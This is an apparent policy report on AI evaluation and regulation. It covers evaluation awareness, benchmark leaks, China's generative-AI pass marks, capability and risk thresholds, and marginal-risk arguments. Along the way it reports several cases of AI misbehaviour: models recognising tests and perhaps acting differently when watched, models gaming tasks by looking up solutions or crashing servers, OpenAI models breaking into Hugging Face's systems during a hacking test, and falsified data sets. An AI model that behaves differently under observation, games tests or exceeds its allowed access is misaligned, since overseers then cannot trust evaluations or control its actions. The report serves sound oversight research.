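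Testers can also make a score too high. If they adjust their prompts until the model does well on 100 questions, and then report its score on the same 100, the score partly reflects those adjustments. Models also sometimes find a way to score points without doing the intended task. NIST found models that looked up solutions to hacking challenges online, or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness in it.

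Nobody can tell when testers have found a model's full ability, so a standard can't require them to find it. It can instead require a minimum number of attempts and hours, a set of tools, and a check of the transcripts for shortcuts. Testers would then report a low score as the most they could get from the model with that much effort.

### When a model recognises the test

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators search this text for remarks that the situation looks like a test. Researchers call recognizing a likely test *evaluation awareness*. The table combines Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’*, 2025), its later figure for Claude Mythos Preview (from a summary called *Evaluation Awareness*), and results from OpenAI's report on Astra.

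| Model | Where evaluators looked | How often they found signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Remarks in Anthropic's automated tests | About 13% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | The model's internal activity in Anthropic's tests | About 29% of transcripts |
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 27.7% of samples |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests, at the same effort setting as GPT-5.5 | 41.1% of samples |
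| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests, at the highest effort setting | 50.6% of samples |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning on OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 9.6% of tasks |

Most of these rows can't be compared directly because the tests and methods differ, but Apollo's two figures at the same effort setting can be, and they show a rise. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models did.

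A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add a harmless kind of label to its code only when it believes it is being tested. Researchers then look for cases where the labels appear but the reasoning doesn't mention a test. Ordinary models don't add such labels, so their evaluators can't use this method to detect unstated awareness.

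A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts several experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download) voiced suspicion of being tested, it had little effect on how they behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that voicing this suspicion made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced how often models took covert actions.

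A model could also look more dangerous than it is if it recognizes that it is being tested. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it identifies them as fake, the 60 attacks in 499 runs overstate the danger. The institute could not yet say how much suspecting a simulation affected Astra's actions.

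Some evaluators have limited what they will conclude from tests. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and believed that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence about the model's intentions because the time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. NPR reported a warning from Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

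More realistic tests should help. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra said it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, far less often than in Apollo's artificial scenarios but more often than the 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unvoiced suspicion still could.

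Some evaluators are more hopeful about what can be learned from today's tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't pursuing a very long-term goal when they game a task. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers test results among the best evidence that companies have about safety. Their view is reasonable, especially for bad results, which are harder to dismiss than clean ones. For example, the 17 falsified data sets gave OpenAI a specific behaviour to work on, however often it occurs outside the test.

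A standard could require evaluators to report how often the model said it might be in a test, and to report the results of those runs separately. It should not set a maximum rate, because developers could meet the limit by training their models not to say so.

### Public tests and secret ones

Tests can become less informative over time. A test *saturates* when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI retired two of its tests for hidden malicious instructions because they had saturated. A test *leaks* when its questions or answers get into a model's training data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) recounts that in 2024, researchers wrote a fresh equivalent of a popular set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by up to 8%. Leaks are also hard to find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares four ways to detect them and concludes that no single one covers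 every type of leak.

How a leaked test misleads a regulator depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge will look more dangerous than it is, and the regulator will be too cautious, but a model that has learned the expected answers to a test of good behaviour will look safer than it is. Even a description of the test may be enough to make a model look safer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reviews an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, without any sign in their reasoning that they had recognised a test.

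Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to train on its questions. The classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 takes this secrecy furthest. According to Tom's Hardware, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST were to build it, and the NSA was to set the threshold for which models the voluntary federal review covers. But because the benchmark is classified, independent researchers can't check whether it measures hacking ability well or whether its answers are correct.

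Those checks matter because benchmarks contain mistakes. The Princeton researchers found that a customer service benchmark called τ-bench marked some correct work as wrong, which made agents look overconfident when their confidence was justified. When the researchers used only tasks without known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. In a classified benchmark, only people with clearance could catch such errors.

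NIST has started to combine public methods with private questions. In July 2026 it launched a programme that uses common metrics to test models on data it keeps from developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first subjects, so the programme isn't aimed mainly at dangerous abilities. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry that has both good and harmful uses. Scale developed it with CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models reached roughly 67% accuracy, so the test is not yet saturated. A Scale executive argued that governments need their own tests because models overfit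 to widely shared ones. Scale builds such tests and has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on leaks supports it.

When an evaluator sends private test questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could keep a copy. A standard could forbid the developer from doing so, or require the evaluator to run the model on separate machines. It could also ask outside experts with clearance to review the questions, replace some each year and publish the retired ones so that anyone could look for mistakes.

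### Which procedures could become rules?

Two sets of government guidance now explain how to run automated tests. One is AI 800-2, a voluntary draft that NIST released in January 2026 and opened for comment until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test and reporting the result. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft advises evaluators to document how they will use the result, think carefully before giving models internet access and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. The Princeton researchers objected that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, rather than as a basic requirement.

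*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide builds on the NIST draft with more detail for outside evaluators. On elicitation, for example, it tells them to split the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the total for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the final test.

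Many of these procedures leave records that a regulator could inspect, which makes them suitable for binding rules.

| Procedure | Gap it narrows | Could a law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| State what the test measures before running it | Validity | Yes, in a document filed in advance |
| Use separate questions for adjusting prompts and for the final score | Elicitation | Yes, but not in fixed proportions, which the network calls a rule of thumb |
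| Record the model version, settings, attempts and safeguards | Elicitation | Yes |
| Repeat trials and report a margin of error | Sampling | Yes, once the regulator sets a failure rate to rule out |
| Keep full logs and check them for shortcuts | Elicitation and leaks | Yes, with secure storage for dangerous material |
| Report signs that the model recognised the test | Test recognition | Yes for voiced signs, but nobody can reliably measure silent ones |
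| Show that the score predicts real harm | Validity | Only partly, since experts would have to judge the argument |
| Bring out the model's full ability | Elicitation | Only as a minimum effort |

The EU is closest to making such procedures binding. The network's guide notes that an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (sound results within the test) and external validity (results that hold outside it). The Code's signatories have therefore accepted the principle, and regulators could use the guide to decide whether an evaluation meets it. In the United States, the minimum requirements that the FRONTIER Act calls for could include the same procedures.

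The guide covers only part of what a testing standard needs. It leaves out red teaming, uplift studies, most issues specific to AI agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so a regulator would still need an acceptance criterion. In August 2026, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, on assessing the real-world effects of particular applications. Its comment period closed on 6 October.

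A law could also specify when quick tests must lead to longer ones. The AI Security Institute's early plan had three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, then one to two weeks of testing with some manual work, then several weeks that could include full red teaming and uplift studies. A worrying or surprising result in one tier would trigger the next. This would save scarce experts' time, but the institute did not say how often the quick tests would miss a danger that the slower ones would find.

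## Can a general-purpose model be given a fixed pass mark?

China already sets fixed pass marks for general-purpose models. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, whether people use it to write poems or to ask about medicines.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the marks in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard known as GB/T 45654-2025, kept them and took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

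- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of people's rights, such as defamation or endangering someone's health
- two failings, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, that matter for sensitive services such as medical information

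The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more on each political and discrimination risk and 20 or more on each other risk. It also writes one bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history and gender, so a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive topic. Testers then draw questions at random.

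| What testers check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
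| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The developer runs these tests. The 2024 document also lets it hire an outside agency. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of a 2024 draft written by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, reports that practically nobody did, according to industry insiders. The standard is formally a recommendation, but developers of services that could influence public opinion must file them with the internet regulator, and they use the standard to prepare their applications.

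### How the marks work in practice

The developer's own results are only part of the process. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (Bit Wise), which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that the company then gives provincial officials test accounts before release, and the officials or their contractors run tests that they don't publish. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer said that it isn't really possible to fail, though a company can keep repeating these steps for a long time. The officials' questions cover politics and President Xi Jinping, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Euronews (2024).

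Officials may also expect more than the written minimum. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of 97%. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gave a figure of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Practice may have changed since the final standard appeared. If it hasn't, the real pass mark is higher than the published one and applicants have to guess it, which removes much of the benefit of a fixed number.

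The system does handle many products. Developers had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator also pursues developers who don't file. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide for companies, reports that a campaign launched in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, and that failure to file was one of its main targets.

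It is much harder to tell whether the marks reduce harm. The government publishes successful filings but not failed ones, so outsiders can't compare models that passed with models that didn't. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that authorities removed, in three months of enforcement, 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content they considered illegal or harmful, but some of it may have come from services that never took the test.

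The evidence is better on how the system affects companies. Chinese police inspected registered models and services in 2026 and found that most operators had concentrated their security resources on reducing inappropriate responses. *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*, in the state newspaper Global Times, adds that most lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data. The standard also has rules for training data, but companies seem to have worked hardest on the part officials can check by typing in a question.

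A precise pass mark can also depend on a disputed judgement about what counts as acceptable. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped to write, and found that they treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The researchers then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and instead described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. That answer might pass with a Chinese tester but fail with one elsewhere. Another government could copy the 90% pass mark but would still have to write its own definition of an acceptable answer.

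### What a 90% mark allows

If a tester samples 1,000 answers and 100 are unacceptable, the model passes. The result also depends partly on luck. For a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

A model whose true rate is exactly 90% will therefore usually score between 88% and 92% and fail about half the time. A model with a true rate of 88% has about a 3% chance of passing. If its developer can draw ten fresh samples from a large bank and report the best score, that chance rises to about one in four.

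An overall rate can also hide complete failure on a particular harm. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the minimum of 50 on one political risk makes up 2.5%. A model could fail every question on three such risks, answer everything else acceptably and still score about 92.5%. A regulator could prevent this by setting a separate mark for each risk, but it would then need many more questions on each risk than the 25 or so in a draw of 1,000.

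The failure rate is still a reasonable measure for offensive text. A million insults do roughly twice as much damage as half a million, so halving the rate removes about half the harm. The public may reasonably tolerate some failures in return for a useful product.

Help with a weapon is different because one good answer may be all an attacker needs. A model that refuses 95% of requests for dangerous instructions meets China's pass mark for refusals, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

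Suppose 10,000 people a year make 100 attempts each. The model would answer 50,000 of their million requests. Most of those answers might be useless, but a regulator that wanted to expect no more than one answer in ten years would have to set the limit at one answer per 10 million requests. By the rule of three, a tester would need 30 million trials without a failure to show that a model met that limit.

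China has not applied its percentages to this problem. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to AI's possible use in creating biological or chemical weapons but included no test for this. The 2025 standard doesn't list weapons among its 31 risks. A separate policy document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, does cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its own benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had started building another benchmark, aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers.

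These Chinese standards don't set a pass mark for catastrophic harm. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped draft the standards, said in an interview that China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red teaming. It depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government, according to ChinAI's summary in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also found that Chinese regulators still focus more on content than on catastrophic misuse.

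### Where medicines, cars and aircraft get their numbers

Older industries have pass marks for deadly risks. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set one for new type 2 diabetes drugs, after evidence that an existing drug might cause heart attacks. Companies had to compare heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in patients who did and didn't take the new drug. If the results couldn't rule out an 80% increase in risk, at 95% confidence, the company needed more evidence before approval. If they ruled out 80% but not 30%, it could generally sell the drug while running another trial. In 2020, after completed trials had found no increase in heart attacks or strokes, the FDA proposed dropping the requirement.

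The FDA could write this rule because it knew which harm to count and which patients would take the drug. The developer of a chatbot can't recruit a trial population that represents all its users and their purposes, and may replace the model before a long trial ends.

Car regulators rely on a standard crash. In one US test, a car hits a rigid barrier head-on at up to 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) with a dummy the size of an average man in the front seat. The dummy's chest may not compress by more than 63 mm, and the force on each thigh may not exceed 10 kilonewtons. Researchers based such limits on experiments on how much force a human body can withstand. One crash can represent many others because bodies are similar and investigators have decades of records on how cars crash. Nobody has comparable records of how general-purpose models cause harm, or a standard misuse that could represent the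 rest.

Aircraft regulators set their best-known limit for failures that could destroy an aircraft. The usual account of its origin starts with past accidents, when serious ones happened about once per million flight hours and about a tenth came from failures in aircraft systems. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the risk among them:

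(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Each such failure is therefore allowed about once per billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new aircraft for that long before approving it, so engineers calculate the rate from how often its parts fail. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, the rate rises to about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit.

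An AI developer might want to make the same calculation for a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and a filter that blocks dangerous answers. It would need to know how often each fails and how often the same trick defeats both. Attackers look for such tricks, whereas hydraulic systems don't face an opponent who studies them.

Aviation regulators don't rely on such probabilities for the aircraft's own software either, because there is no accepted way to establish rates that low. Instead, they require a stricter development process for software whose failure could be more severe. A regulator who set a one-in-a-billion limit for an AI model would therefore be requiring something that aviation regulators don't require of much simpler programs.

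China's mandatory standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027, instead requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, officials will combine tests with an assessment of the manufacturer and a review of its *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. The comparison with a human works because driving is one task that millions of people do. It is hard to identify an equivalent person for a model that writes software, comforts teenagers and answers chemistry questions.

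### Why one number can't cover every use

A model's score depends on the mix of questions, and there is no natural mix for a general-purpose model. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 1% of ordinary questions and 30% of difficult ones. If a tenth of the questions are difficult, it scores 96.1% and passes China's test, which requires 90%. If half are difficult, it scores 84.5% and fails. Because each Chinese developer writes its own question bank, a 90% score at one company may not be comparable to a 90% score at another. A shared bank would solve this problem, but developers could then train on it.

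A single number also can't separate helpful uses of an ability from harmful ones. The skill that let Claude Mythos Preview find thousands of unknown software flaws helps both people who fix software and people who attack it. A maximum score for hacking would keep the model from both groups. The right limit would also change over time, because a model that finds a flaw does less damage once most computers have the fix.

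The harm also depends on safeguards and on who has access. China's 90% mark applies to the model's original output, before any filter. If 10% of that output is unacceptable and a filter catches nine-tenths of it, users see unacceptable answers only 1% of the time. But if a developer publishes a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests, someone who downloads it could train it to stop refusing. A bank's staff, the general public and anyone with a copy of the model face or create different risks, but the model would get the same score for all of them.

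Developers also train towards any target that stays fixed. The Wall Street Journal found agencies in China that help companies prepare for the official test, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025). The standard calls for new questions every month, which makes the test harder to memorise. Some of the coaching probably makes the models better at avoiding the listed content, as the regulator intends, but it does little for harms that aren't on the list.

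The same thing happens with physical products. After the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing crashes that strike only the front corner on the driver's side, carmakers improved their designs. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver's-side ratings, and only one earned a good rating. Volkswagen went further and wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Both cases involved known tests of products with one main use, yet regulators or testers had to look beyond those tests to find the problem.

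### The case for fixed marks all the same

A fixed mark is much harder to dispute than a judgement. Under the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, developers set their own criteria. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model has strong reasons to make those criteria lenient, or to explain away disappointing results. If the law requires 90% and the model scores 85%, the company can't release it, however well its report explains the result.

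Fixed marks are also practical for small companies and busy regulators. At two minutes an answer, one person can judge 1,000 answers in about 33 hours. A regulator that receives more than two filings a day, as China's did in September and October, can't send a team of experts to study every model for weeks. If every company faces the same questions and the same mark, a start-up has the same chance of passing as a company with good connections.

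A pass mark also doesn't have to identify the exact point at which danger begins. Most American states set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08%, though drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at that level. The limit is useful because police can measure it and drivers know what it is. The aircraft limit rests partly on a rough assumption that there are 100 possible catastrophic failures, but it has given engineers a demanding target.

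These are good arguments for using a pass mark as a minimum. A model that fails an easy test of known harms shouldn't go on sale, however sophisticated its developer's explanation. But the arguments don't justify treating a pass as proof that the model is safe, and Chinese officials don't appear to do so, since they run further tests of their own. The danger is that companies will do only the minimum, as the police inspections suggest many did.

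A fixed mark is most likely to work when testers can agree on what a failure looks like, each failure does limited damage, and the test resembles real use. The table applies these conditions to six harms.

| Harm | Could a fixed mark work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting or discriminatory text | Yes, within one country or culture | Failures are common enough to count, and the damage grows roughly with their number |
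| Refusing harmless questions | Yes | Testers can write many clear examples, and a single refusal rarely does much damage |
| Revealing personal data from training | Yes, for simple extraction attempts | Developers can put invented records into the training data and count how many the model reveals |
| Wrong answers from a product with one purpose, such as checking drug doses | Yes, for the product | The developer can define the users, the questions and the correct answers |
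| Encouraging self-harm | Only as a minimum | One failure can be fatal, and the danger may develop over a long conversation |
| Help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks | No, not as proof of safety | One success may be catastrophic, and attackers choose requests that the test left out |

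## What else could decide whether a model is acceptable?

When a fixed pass mark can't show that a model is safe enough, a regulator needs another criterion for accepting it. Laws, bills and company policies use six such criteria.

| Criterion | The model is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | It lacks certain dangerous abilities, or has safeguards to match them |
| Risk threshold | The chance of serious harm stays below a stated limit |
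| Marginal risk | It adds little to the risk from models that people can already use |
| Reasonable practicability | Any further safeguard would cost far more than it is worth |
| Benefit test | Its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Safety case | A reviewer accepts the developer's argument that it is safe |

Most real texts combine several of these, but they can give opposite verdicts on the same model.

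### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

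Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model reaches one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage the people who rely on them. The fourth covers automated research. It applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. At each threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

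The main advantage of thresholds is that testers can measure an ability before release, while the probability of an attack depends on people they don't know. With a threshold, a company also knows in advance when it will need better safeguards and can start building them early. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory "capability-based" safety rules, which would suit OpenAI because it already works this way. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Anthropic's policy concedes part of this point by acknowledging that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

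Even a precise threshold only establishes when safeguards are required. Someone still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and at OpenAI the company's leaders make that decision. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

A developer can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, in one of five versions of its policy that took effect between February and July. Frequent revision may be sensible when the science changes this quickly, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a model met the existing standard or the developer changed the standard to fit the model.

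### What developers have done at a threshold

When a model might have a dangerous ability, developers have usually assumed that it does and added safeguards. Several companies did this for biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 that May with filters against dangerous answers and tighter security against theft. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High risk in cybersecurity.

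In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. Steidler (2026), in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, writes that the company told the Trump administration about the model on 7 April.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

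That summer, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards throughout training.

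OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes how the company reached its verdict. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

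OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

This is good evidence that a threshold can delay a valuable product, but weaker evidence that the delay was long enough, because OpenAI judged both the danger and the remedy and decided that Astra was fit for release only 25 days after the first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had started to rewrite the framework during that time.

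### The EU lets developers set the bar

Under the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), each developer that signs must write its own acceptance criteria. For each of the four listed risks, it must define measurable *tiers* of risk based on what the model can do, and it may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of harm. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and why this ensures that the risks are acceptable.

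Suppose a developer defines three tiers of cyberattack ability. A model in the lowest tier can solve textbook exercises, one in the middle can break into a poorly defended company, and one in the highest can break into a bank without help. The developer accepts a model in the middle tier if it has filters in place, but doesn't accept one in the highest. It places a model in the highest tier if the model completes half of a set of simulated bank attacks.

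The Code also requires a *safety margin*. For example, the developer might treat the model as having reached the highest tier at 30% of the simulated attacks instead of 50%. The margin has to allow for abilities the testers failed to bring out, improvements after the test, and safeguards that attackers learn to bypass. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed. It can restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the model again. When it proceeds, its report to the AI Office must justify the decision in detail and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

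The obvious objection is that companies decide for themselves what is acceptable. One developer could accept a model that can break into banks, provided it has filters, while another refuses to release the same model, and both could have followed the Code's procedure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, replies that developers must fix their criteria in advance, so they can't loosen them when a release date approaches. But a company can still choose lenient criteria in advance, or update its framework between models.

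The AI Office doesn't have to accept the bar a company sets. It receives the unredacted frameworks and reports, so it can compare companies' tiers and ask the most lenient company to explain its choices. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. How much the criteria restrain companies will therefore depend on whether the office challenges weak ones, and it has had enforcement powers only since August.

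### Limits on risk

A *risk threshold* limits harm directly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has proposed one for major industrial sites. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A single limit could apply to every AI model, whatever its abilities, and each developer could choose the cheapest way to meet it. The regulator would have to state openly how much risk it accepts on the public's behalf.

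The weakness of a numerical limit is that a model's risk is hard to estimate. Engineers can calculate how often a chemical tank will leak from records of similar tanks, but when Murray and colleagues modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks, estimates from their human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold. The EU Code reflects this difficulty. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may express the result either as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or as a word such as "moderate", which is hard to compare with a limit of 1 in 5,000.

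A regulator also has to choose what to compare the model with. In this invented example, a model is allowed to add at most 0.10 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major attack.

| Situation | Yearly risk of an attack | Risk added by the new model, compared with this situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 1.00% | 0.35 points | Fails |
| Rival models only | 1.30% | 0.05 points | Passes |
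| Rival models and the new model | 1.35% | | |

The model fails if the regulator compares it with a world without AI, but passes if compared with the models already available. A capability threshold would not depend on any of these percentages. If the model can guide an amateur through an attack, it has reached the threshold and needs extra safeguards, even if a rival model can do the same.

### Comparison with other models

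People who favour the second comparison call the 0.05 points the model's *marginal risk*. Keeping the new model off the market would remove only those 0.05 points, because attackers could still use rival models. The public would lose the new model's benefits and still face the other 0.30 points.

Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain why it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It now worries that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

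GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Judging models by marginal risk lets small additions accumulate. If six more developers each release a model that adds 0.05 percentage points, all six pass, and the yearly risk rises from 1.35% to 1.65%. Each company can blame the others, and nobody is accountable for the total. Marginal risk is also hard to measure, since an analyst who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 3% can't reliably detect a difference of 0.05 points.

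Three current texts limit the argument in different ways. Anthropic's policy makes it harder to use. If the company concludes that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must all approve the report.

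The EU Code requires less testing for a model that is at least as safe as a *safe reference model*. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. To qualify as a reference, a model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. This requirement slows the build-up of minor differences across successive models, because a model accepted by comparison hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't become the next reference.

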